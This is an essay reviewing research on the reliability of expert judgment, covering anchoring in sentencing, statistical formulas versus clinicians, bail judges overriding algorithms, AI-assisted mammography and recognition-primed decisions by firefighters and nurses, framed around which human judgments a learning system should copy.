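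In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals the relevant law and a file on a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read that the prosecutor wanted either three or nine months on probation, and were told that this number was random. In another, the participants rolled dice to set the prosecutor's demand, and the experimenters had loaded the dice to give three or nine. Of these participants, 79% said the number was irrelevant to their decision. Yet those who rolled a nine gave an average sentence of nearly eight months, while those who rolled a three gave a little over five.

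*Blind or Biased?* (Englich 2006) makes clear that junior lawyers who had only begun to work in criminal courts rolled the dice, though retellings tend to say the experienced judges did. The samples were small, with 39 people in the first of these experiments and 52 in the second, and the margins of error around the measured effects extend almost to zero. The dice experiment seems never to have been directly replicated, so its exact numbers deserve little weight.

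The broader finding, that anchors influence legal decisions, has stronger support. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Comparing high anchors with low ones gave an effect size (d) of 0.91, which fell to 0.62 after they adjusted for failures that researchers had probably left unpublished. The effect was slightly smaller for legal professionals (0.84) than for laypeople (0.94), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Individual results varied widely, even within a single paper on experienced international arbitrators, where one comparison gave 1.75 and another 0.03.

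Irrelevant anchors also had an effect, though a somewhat smaller one than demands from the parties to the case. It makes sense for the demands to have more influence, since a prosecutor's demand may reflect how serious the crime is.

Englich reports that experienced judges were just as biased as junior lawyers but felt much more certain of their sentences. Choosing whom to emulate by how confident they sound would therefore not improve accuracy, and would make errors harder to spot.

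The order in which professional philosophers consider moral dilemmas affects their judgments, even though they spend their careers checking whether their judgments about different cases are consistent. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man in front of it. People who consider the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly. Order effects were about as large among philosophers as among the other groups, and the order of the cases also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

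In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects, which suggests that the philosophers weren't just answering in a hurry. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very dilemmas, or that they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, were just as susceptible. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists on five well-known biases. The ethicists still showed some of the biases, but had a small advantage over laypeople in some cases.

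These results mean that a system trained on a philosopher's moral judgments will partly learn the effects of question order. The builder can easily correct for this by shuffling the questions for each person and averaging the answers. The results don't show which verdict on the trolley problem is correct.

### Choosing better reasoners and training them

In Stanovich and West's research, SAT scores were at best a modest predictor of how well people avoid bias, but a careful thinking style seems to predict it somewhat better. Psychologists often measure this style with the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

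In 2011 Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Keith Stanovich found a correlation of about .49 between scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test and overall performance on 15 reasoning problems, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in people's performance. The test predicted performance better than intelligence did. Part of the correlation is built in, because the test consists of trick questions and many of the reasoning problems are trick questions too.

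Anchoring is harder to select against. The title of *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* is also its conclusion. If a person's score on one set of anchoring questions barely predicts their score on the next, a builder can't use the scores to find people who resist anchors, even if such people exist.

Asking candidates how biased they are won't work either. *Confronting Cognitive "Anchoring Effect" and "Blind Spot" Biases In Federal Sentencing* (Bennett, 2014) describes research on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to notice biases in others and miss them in themselves. Bennett, a US federal judge who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, thinks his colleagues have this blind spot.

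Training does somewhat better. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues gave people one session with either an educational video or a computer game that let them make biased judgments and then explained their mistakes. The game reduced the biases it covered, including anchoring, by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced bias by about 19% both times. These are good results for one session, but most of the bias remained, and the tests closely resembled the training. In a later experiment, business and other professional students who had already taken such training were less likely to choose the biased solution to a case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, even though nothing in the exercise reminded them of the training.

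Merely warning people is less promising. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* reports a failed attempt to confirm that a warning helps people move further from a starting number they came up with themselves.

Changing what people see and when they see it may work better than trying to change the people themselves. US federal judges receive a report on each defendant, which gives the sentencing range recommended by official guidelines near the beginning. Bennett proposes moving the range to the end, so that judges write down a provisional sentence first and then have to explain any gap between the two. Builders collecting expert judgments to copy could likewise withhold any suggestive number until the expert has committed to an answer.

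### Shared errors and everyday work

These experiments are good at revealing which way people lean, and so which errors would survive if a builder averaged many people's judgments.

Whether people share an error can depend on their circumstances as well as their minds. If half the lawyers in the loaded-dice experiment roll a three and half roll a nine, their average sentence is about six and a half months, and the influence of the dice is noise that largely cancels out. If they all worked in a district where prosecutors habitually ask for nine months, the same weakness would make them all lean towards nine. This bias would bring their average to nearly eight months, however many lawyers there were.

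A system trained to copy these lawyers would learn to follow the prosecutor's demand if the case notes include it, because the lawyers did. A builder could delete the demand from the notes, but the system would then lose any legitimate information it conveys about the crime.

Experiments are much worse at showing how often any of this does harm. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that researchers can always design problems that make people look good or bad, so collecting more examples of either won't settle how well people reason. Suppose a shortcut gives a nurse the right answer in 95% of the cases she meets at work. To test whether she uses it, a psychologist has to write problems from the other 5%, because those are the only cases where the shortcut and the correct method give different answers. She may get all of these problems wrong and still be very good at her job.

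Studies of real decisions have their own problems. Englich cites analyses of court files in which sentences closely followed what prosecutors had asked for. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but prosecutors also ask for longer sentences when the crime is worse, so sentences would still correlate with their demands even if judges ignored them.

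## Comparisons of experts with statistical formulas

Researchers can test how well experts do on ordinary cases by comparing them with a statistical formula, a fixed rule that combines cues into a prediction. They take a set of real cases, such as applicants to a college, and ask an expert to predict how each will turn out. They then apply the formula to the same information and compare both sets of predictions with what happened. Because the cases come from the experts' ordinary work, using a shortcut that is usually right counts in the expert's favor.

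### Parole in Illinois

The sociologist Ernest Burgess published what seems to be the earliest comparison of experts with a statistical formula in 1928. He listed 21 facts about men on parole from Illinois prisons, such as their age, offence and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every fact that experts considered favourable. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

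Prison psychiatrists had also predicted whether the men would succeed on parole. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht gives figures for two of them in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025). When they expected a man to succeed, the first psychiatrist was right 85% of the time and the second 80%. When they expected him to fail, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%. Burgess predicted success for anyone with at least ten points, and was right about 86% of the expected successes and 51% of the expected failures. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for every man.

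Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, put the number of men in the study at 3,000, while Recht puts it at 1,000. They report that three psychiatrists were slightly better than the points at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. No psychiatrist beat the points at predicting failure in either account.

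### Meehl's book and the meta-analyses

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He restricted the question to predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, and the formula could not use any information that the expert lacked. According to Grove and Meehl, the formula did at least as well as the expert in every study. (Meehl had originally scored one study for the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

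In one of these studies, college counsellors predicted new students' grades. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus further tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. For women, the counsellors did as well as the formula, but for men the formula explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

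Another study compared predictions of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Adding up the items on a 30-item scale by rule put about 81% of 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome categories. The hospital's psychiatrists, who discussed the patients at a conference, were right about 45% of the time. The scale did far better even though many of its items were doubtful staff impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character.

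William Grove and colleagues later analyzed 136 studies and published the full analysis in 2000. They counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was at least about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The experts had more information than the formula in most studies and never had less. Their experience and training made little difference to how they compared with the formula. The eight studies that favored experts had no obvious feature in common, so Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and the experts' extra information.

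Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues got a similar result in 2006. Formulas did better on 52% of the 48 predictions they compiled, experts did better on 10%, and there was little difference on 38%.

Experts often do as well as formulas, so "formulas beat experts" is too strong as a summary of any single field. In medical diagnosis, for example, rules have rarely beaten doctors' judgment in the few direct comparisons, and the two often differ mainly in how readily they classify someone as ill. But even a tie weakens a builder's case for copying an expert, because the formula costs less and anyone can read it.

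*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. It measured accuracy by the correlation between the predictions and how people later performed.

| What was predicted | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
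| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| University grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

The formulas explained about 19% of the variation in job performance between people, and the experts' judgments explained about 8%. Many of these experts knew the job and the organisation well. But on the strictest estimate of how the formulas would do with new applicants, their advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. In one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings beat the formula by .74 to .54.

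### Where experts lose accuracy

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik that separates what cues can predict from how a person uses them. Leaving aside any insight that the formula lacks, an expert's accuracy is

**predictability × quality of weights × consistency**

Predictability is how well the best formula's predictions correlate with the outcomes. The quality of the weights is how closely the expert's usual way of weighing the cues agrees with that formula, and consistency is how closely her actual judgments follow her usual way. Suppose the best formula achieves a correlation of .50, and the expert scores .80 on both quality of weights and consistency. Her accuracy is then .50 × .80 × .80 = .32, more than a third lower than the formula's, though neither weakness is severe on its own.

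Kuncel and colleagues report that the insight term missing from the equation above is usually zero or very small. An expert may have good reason to depart from her usual weighting, for example by giving one applicant's work history extra weight, but such departures usually add little or nothing to her accuracy. This is also why a formula fitted to an expert's own judgments can predict better than she does.

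Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that formulas outperform experts because people are much better at choosing and reading cues than at combining them. He cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors coded the features they saw in each biopsy, then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. Some correlations were in the wrong direction. But the features the doctors had coded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them with a regression formula.

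A severity rating isn't quite a forecast of survival, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors. Even so, a system trained on their overall ratings would learn to produce numbers that are useless for predicting survival. A system trained to code biopsies as they did, with weights fitted to survival times, would keep their skill at coding without relying on their overall ratings.

A formula's weights don't even need to be very good. Dawes describes an attempt to predict faculty ratings of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the later faculty ratings, though that figure is based on only 23 students. A regression formula with three cues correlated .38 with them when tested on students whose data were not used to fit it. When Dawes put the cues on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation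 was .48.

Equal weights can predict almost as well as the best possible weights. Suppose two unrelated cues on the same scale correlate .40 and .30 with the outcome. The best weights give a correlation of √(.40² + .30²) = .50, while equal weights give (.40 + .30)/√2, or about .495. Weights fitted to a small sample can easily predict worse than equal weights, and Dawes recommends having 15 or 20 cases per cue before trusting the fitted weights more.

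Putting the cues on a common scale matters, however. Grove and Meehl found that adding up raw scores did not work as well as using fitted weights. If someone adds a test score out of 800 to a grade average out of 4, the grades hardly affect the total.

### The broken leg

Many clinicians objected that a formula can't account for what is unusual about a case. Meehl had anticipated this with the example of Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula predicts that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will rightly ignore the formula.

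Meehl accepted that people can notice such things, but he said someone should check how often they are right when they say that a case is different. Suppose a friend of the professor overrules the formula on 60 Fridays and predicts that the professor won't go. On 10 of them, the professor really can't go. On the other 50, what the friend noticed makes no difference, and the professor goes on 45. The friend is right on 15 of the 60 Fridays, and the formula would have been right on 45. Noticing real broken legs doesn't justify overruling the formula if the friend also sees this many where there are none.

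The psychologist Gordon Allport made a more sweeping objection in 1942. He wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because his own life determines what he will do. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill later answered a similar complaint about medicine, arguing that if every patient were unique in that sense, doctors would have no more basis than statisticians for learning from past patients.

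### Whether the contest is rigged

Recht accepts the evidence but thinks the formula's victory is almost guaranteed by the rules of the contest. Take all the people with the same recorded information, and let q be the share of them for whom the event happens. If a forecaster gives each of them the same prediction p, the average score for the group is

**q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)**

where S(p, 1) is the score for predicting p when the event happens, and S(p, 0) the score when it doesn't. The best p therefore depends only on q and the scoring rule. If S is the squared error, the best prediction is q itself. Finding it is a matter of counting past cases, which is what a statistical formula does.

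Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. Someone who gives each parolee a 30% chance of reoffending gets an average squared error of 0.30 × 0.70² + 0.70 × 0.30² = 0.21. An expert with no other information might give half of them 10% and the other half 50%. If her choice of who gets which figure is no better than chance, her error rises to 0.25.

This proves that nobody can beat the best possible formula using the same records, but not that a formula fitted to past cases will come close to the best one. It also doesn't explain why Burgess did so well just by counting points, or why the counsellors' interviews didn't help them. In most of the studies, the experts had extra information, so they could have beaten the formulas, but they rarely did. The theory explains part of the result, but researchers had to learn the rest by studying people.

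Recht's stronger point is that the rules of such a contest leave out benefits that a family doctor or trial judge may consider. The contest requires reducing each case to machine-readable data, choosing a few possible outcomes, and agreeing on a score. He also argues that averages matter less to the person whose life the decision affects. This argument is weaker than it looks, since a patient choosing between a doctor and a formula would presumably want whichever is more often right about patients like her, though she may well also want things that the score doesn't count.

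### What remains for human judgment

People still have to decide which cues to collect, and often they have to do the measuring, as when a clinician records a patient's facial expression. Meehl also thought that experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. A formula can estimate whether a patient will respond to a given treatment, but it can't come up with a treatment that nobody has listed. (Language models can now turn medical notes into usable data and answer open-ended questions themselves, so these limits on formulas are not limits on machines in general.)

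A formula can sometimes be used even without a measure of the outcome. Dawes considers a university that wants to admit students who will flourish professionally decades later. Nobody can measure that in time to fit the formula's weights. The university could still use human judgment to choose which qualities matter, then add them up consistently.

Researchers disagree more about how well formulas cope with change. Recht warns that populations change faster than people update their formulas, and that some medical risk scores go unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main components of job performance have changed little, and that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless a cue starts to predict the opposite outcome. Both could be right about their own fields. Someone who relies on a formula or copies an expert needs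 to keep checking the formula or the expert's habits against recent outcomes, since either may be out of date.

Recht also worries that practitioners who always defer to an app's formula may lose their expertise, and that following rules all day is dull enough to make them careless. This would matter to anyone hoping to keep collecting good human judgments.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Experts often see a formula's recommendation and can overrule it. This should combine the formula's consistency with a person's ability to notice unusual facts that the formula leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this with 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The law required these judges to release most defendants before trial while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. An algorithm scored each defendant's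 risk and recommended release or detention. Across 37,855 cases, the judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

Judges' decisions are hard to score because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free. But defendants came before judges more or less at random within a given shift, and some judges released nearly everyone below a certain risk score, so those judges' cases show how such defendants behave when released. Angelova and colleagues used these cases to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They had it release the same share of defendants as each judge did, so that a judge would not look bad just for being lenient.

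The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overruling it raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although that figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The results changed little when the researchers looked only at violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society, which makes it less likely that the judges were simply pursuing a different goal.

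The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded data, so the difference seems to come from how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants soon after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

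This is encouraging for anyone looking for people whose reasoning is worth copying. Among 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of their cases correlated .64 with performance in the second half, after the researchers corrected for statistical noise, so this kind of skill seems to last. But the estimates were too imprecise to identify reliably which judges had it. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation didn't predict it. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but no other background characteristic was clearly related to skill, and this relationship may not hold elsewhere.

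Copying the better judges could also fail. They outperformed an algorithm trained to predict their decisions from the data behind the risk score, so a copy built from those data alone would lose much of what made them better. A builder would also have to record whatever else the judges used. That may be feasible in this court, because the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about what a judge might learn by talking to a defendant.

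### Sharing the work in breast screening

A hospital can use software to decide where expert attention should go, instead of giving an expert a veto over every recommendation. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 105,934 women in Sweden. For half of the women, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. For the other half, as Lund University explains, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

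Screening with the AI system caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 5.0 without it, and that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

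The benefit to patients is less certain than it appears from the first pair of figures. Researchers calculate the share of cancers caught by comparing those found at screening with those that appear afterwards, before or around the time of the next screening. With the AI system, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared afterwards, compared with 1.76 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance. So the share caught rose mostly because screening found more cancers, some of which might not have caused symptoms for years.

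The trial also had no group in which the AI system worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed. The review describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, and one radiologist with AI found about 104% as many. Both differences were within the margin of error.

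## Field studies of experienced decision-makers

Statistical formulas work best with a list of possible outcomes drawn up in advance and records of similar past cases. A fire officer arriving at a burning apartment block rarely has either, and may have less than a minute to decide where the hoses go. Researchers in naturalistic decision making study how experienced people like this officer decide in real working conditions. Their field grew out of work on chess masters and took shape in 1989, when about 30 researchers met to compare findings on firefighters, naval officers, nuclear plant controllers and other professionals. The year before, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* had accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner, and the US Navy had started a research programme on decisions under stress.

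### Reconstructing a decision

Serious emergencies are too rare to study easily by watching people work. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, the full report of a study they first presented in 1986, describe riding along with fire crews and seeing too little to justify the expense.

The researchers interviewed officers. Each officer recounted, from start to finish, an incident that had tested him, usually from the past year. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and went back over it. At each point where he could have acted differently, they asked what he had seen and heard, what he was trying to achieve and what else he had considered. They avoided simply asking why he did something, because people often answer that question with a guess. Such interviews are a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of techniques for identifying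 the cues and strategies behind a skilled judgment.

The 26 officers had an average of 23 years' experience, and their 32 incidents contained 156 decision points. At 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what it usually calls for, without considering anything else. Officers weighed options against each other at only 18, and had to invent a response at the other 11. The researchers had thought it radical to predict that officers in a hurry would compare only two options, but the officers usually considered just one.

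### Recognise, simulate, adjust, act

Klein and colleagues built these results into the recognition-primed decision model. The commander recognises the situation as typical of a kind he has met many times, so he knows what to aim for, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do. If there is time, he imagines carrying out the normal response. If it works, he gives the order, and if he spots a problem, he adjusts the plan. If he can't fix the problem, he drops the plan and imagines the next most typical one, considering the options one at a time without ranking them.

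One officer went through these steps in less than a minute at a highway overpass, where a semi-conscious woman was dangling from the supports of a sign. Two of his crew were holding her by the arms and legs. The usual harness straps on from the front, but she was face down, and he could see that turning her over would endanger everyone. Attaching it from behind would strain her back. He considered a second standard strap, which had the same problem, and then tried to think of a new way to use it that his crew could manage. Finally he thought of the belt firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder, since it fastens easily from behind.

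The belt was designed to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so it was too big for the woman and she slipped through it. Fortunately, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists. This way of making decisions stops at the first plan that seems workable, so a system that copied it faithfully would stop there too, even if it had time to consider a hundred more.

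Noticing that a situation doesn't fit a familiar pattern is also useful. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's weak effect didn't match an ordinary house fire.

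Fire chiefs with no relevant experience did much worse. When an oil tank ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station, the local chiefs, who had never seen anything like it, debated their options at length and achieved very little for two days. The fire was contained after a week, largely because of consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

### Nurses who noticed infections early

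In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein describe the field's best-known attempt to extract experts' knowledge and teach it. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. The researchers asked them about particular babies and assembled a list of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training programme for new nurses that spread widely.

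Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same method for a dangerous bowel disease in newborns. The textbooks listed its signs without separating early ones from late ones. The nurses' accounts suggested an order:

- One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly, make an experienced nurse suspicious enough to look for more.
- If two or more appear along with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, she will usually call a doctor or the charge nurse so that the baby's feeds can stop.
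- A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, means the baby needs attention immediately.

A builder could turn this into a short program that anyone can read and correct. Conjecture hoped to do roughly the same with human reasoning in general.

### What the interviews leave out

Field researchers usually pick their experts by reputation. Militello asked nurse managers to nominate 14 nurses who were expert at assessing patients, and compared them with five who had spent one to three years in intensive care. To her surprise, the two groups used much the same strategies. She suggests that two years may be long enough to learn them. The nominated nurses may also have been better in ways that an interview doesn't reveal, or no better at all. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against treating a style of reasoning as the standard for expertise, since a person might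 reason like an expert and still perform badly.

These studies seldom score the decisions they describe, so they leave open how often the decision-makers were right. Klein and colleagues studied how officers decided and did not mark the decisions as right or wrong. Militello doesn't report how often the nurses' suspicions were correct. According to a grant summary on the database Grantome, the researchers in the earlier nurse study planned to summarise the interviews in a profile and have experienced and novice nurses evaluate it. The nurses could judge whether the profile was familiar, but testing whether it works would require the babies' later test results.

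Suppose a nurse suspects an infection in 40 babies a year, and 10 of them have one. If an interviewer asks about a time when she was right, she will describe one of the 10 and the cues she noticed. The same cues may have been present in the other 30. Militello also asked about false alarms and missed cases, which helps, but a few stories of each kind can't show how often each occurs.

A nurse writing in American Nurse compared newborns' scores on a checklist of signs with whether they had an infection. Of the babies who scored below 10, 97% had no infection. A high score was much less informative because babies with breathing trouble also scored high. The 97% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all the babies tested had an infection.

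People are also poor at reporting their own thinking. The interviewers' focus on particular moments probably reduced guesswork, but an officer who knows that the floor collapsed may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. The researchers also had to infer many of the options. They counted a decision point wherever they could find at least two possible actions, and sometimes suggested actions that only a novice would consider, so it is unsurprising that officers had rarely weighed them. Klein and colleagues presented the model as a hypothesis drawn from their interviews and said their data were not firm evidence for it.

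Anyone who copies an expert's steps from interviews should treat them as a guess about how the expert thinks and test them on new cases. The written steps may also omit the hardest part. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is an excellent rule, but it takes years of walking on roofs to learn how a dangerously spongy one feels, and the fire officers couldn't describe the feeling. Someone copying the rule might have to measure the roof some other way.

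The list of cues may be more useful than the steps. A hospital could record the signs the nurses look for and fit a formula relating them to the babies' test results, much as Einhorn did with the features doctors saw in biopsies. It could then add signs that no nurse can perceive. Researchers at the University of Virginia built an algorithm that monitors newborns' vital signs, and UVA's *Using Vital Signs to Help Predict Outcomes in the NICU* (2021) notes that some abnormal patterns are impossible to see on a standard bedside monitor.

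### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, worked for several years with Gary Klein, who admired its successes. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind, much as a child recognises a dog without being able to say how. They therefore concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice.

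The first is a high-validity environment, where observable cues have a stable relationship with what happens next. There are probably some warning signs before a building collapses. A share's future price is different, because if public information could predict it, traders would already have moved the price. A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets win more money in the long run.

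The second condition is that people have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Firefighters who know house fires well may never have fought a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding, so their experience won't have prepared them for it.

Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is no substitute for checking these conditions. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and weak, repetitive evidence is very consistent. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he understood each one, and he still felt this after figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

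A formula can still be the better choice in an environment that meets both conditions. Kahneman and Klein think formulas clearly beat people where cues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently, and where the task is so predictable that people err mainly through lapses of attention. That leaves intuition for tasks between these extremes, and for tasks where nobody has enough similar cases or a reliable measure of success from which to build a formula.

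Judging an environment's validity by how well its experts perform risks circularity. Kahneman and Klein come close to this when they infer from the failure of Philip Tetlock's political experts that long-term political forecasting is impossible. A builder can avoid the problem by measuring predictability separately, for instance by checking how well a formula predicts new cases. If the formula does well, the cues must be informative, but its failure doesn't show that the environment is invalid, because the formula may lack a cue that the expert can see.

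Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, scored weather forecasters' predictions of temperature and precipitation. The forecasters were highly accurate and agreed closely with one another. They beat an operational forecasting model and roughly tied with a linear regression. The predictability of each task was an excellent guide to their accuracy, which differed far more between tasks than between forecasters. Someone copying a forecaster would therefore gain more from choosing a predictable task than from finding the best forecaster.

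### Professions and parts of professions

The psychologist James Shanteau had sorted professions by whether research found real expertise in them.

| What the research found | Professions |
|---|---|
| Experts performed well | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Experts performed poorly | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
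| Both, depending on the task | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Most of the professions whose experts perform well judge stable things, such as soil, while those whose experts perform poorly mostly predict what people will do. Experts also do better when they get good feedback and outcomes are predictable. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argues that these differences between professions explain why two groups of researchers reached different conclusions about experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields like clinical psychology, while researchers who studied thinking had mostly looked at fields like physics.

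The lists are too coarse for deciding whom to copy. Accountants are among the successes, yet *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that accountants are unlikely to learn enough from experience to become expert at many of their tasks. Kahneman and Klein suspect that nearly every profession belongs in the third row, a pattern they call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting rain than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill in judging whether its shares are cheap.

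Being skilled at one part of a job can make people more dangerous in the parts where they lack skill. An analyst who hears every quarter that she was right about sales has good reason to feel she understands the company, but she feels this even about questions she lacks the skill to answer. Kahneman worries most about people like her. Klein points out, though, that engineers and weather forecasters often refuse questions outside their field, perhaps because they face quick and personal consequences when they are wrong.

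### Environments that teach the wrong lesson

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such environments "wicked", and those with accurate feedback "kind". *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York hospital physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could. He felt patients' tongues, which he believed revealed the disease, and his predictions were always right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

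This physician would pass most of the tests a builder might apply, since he had long experience, a high reputation and a perfect record. A system that copied his verdicts from descriptions of tongues would do badly in another hospital, where nobody would be making them come true by infecting patients with unwashed hands. Training on outcomes wouldn't help if the outcomes came from his own ward, since those patients did develop typhoid. The builder would need records of similar patients whom the physician had never touched.

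Hogarth and colleagues describe the general problem as a mismatch between the setting where a person learns and the setting where she uses what she learned. A doctor who moves from a specialist cancer clinic to a screening programme faces this mismatch.

### Later work and the remaining disagreement

The bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues fit the conditions reasonably well. They get no feedback on the defendants they detain, and experience did not make them more likely to beat the algorithm. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not measure feedback.

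Direct tests of the conditions seem to be rarer than new uses of the interviews. Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026), interviewed people about how they recognise sepsis in adult patients, and turned the results into realistic training scenarios for nursing students. They also used the Delphi method, in which experts answer rounds of questions until they approach a consensus, to seek agreement among leaders in sepsis care on what the training should contain. Such agreement is a sensible basis for a curriculum, but it can reflect an error that the leaders share.

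Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about how often professionals have real skill. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, they discussed executives deciding whether to buy another company or enter a new market. Klein said that such decisions don't take place in high-validity environments but have enough structure for an executive's intuition to be worth hearing. Kahneman trusted that intuition less, because each decision is nearly unique and overconfident risk-takers who get lucky tend to become leaders.

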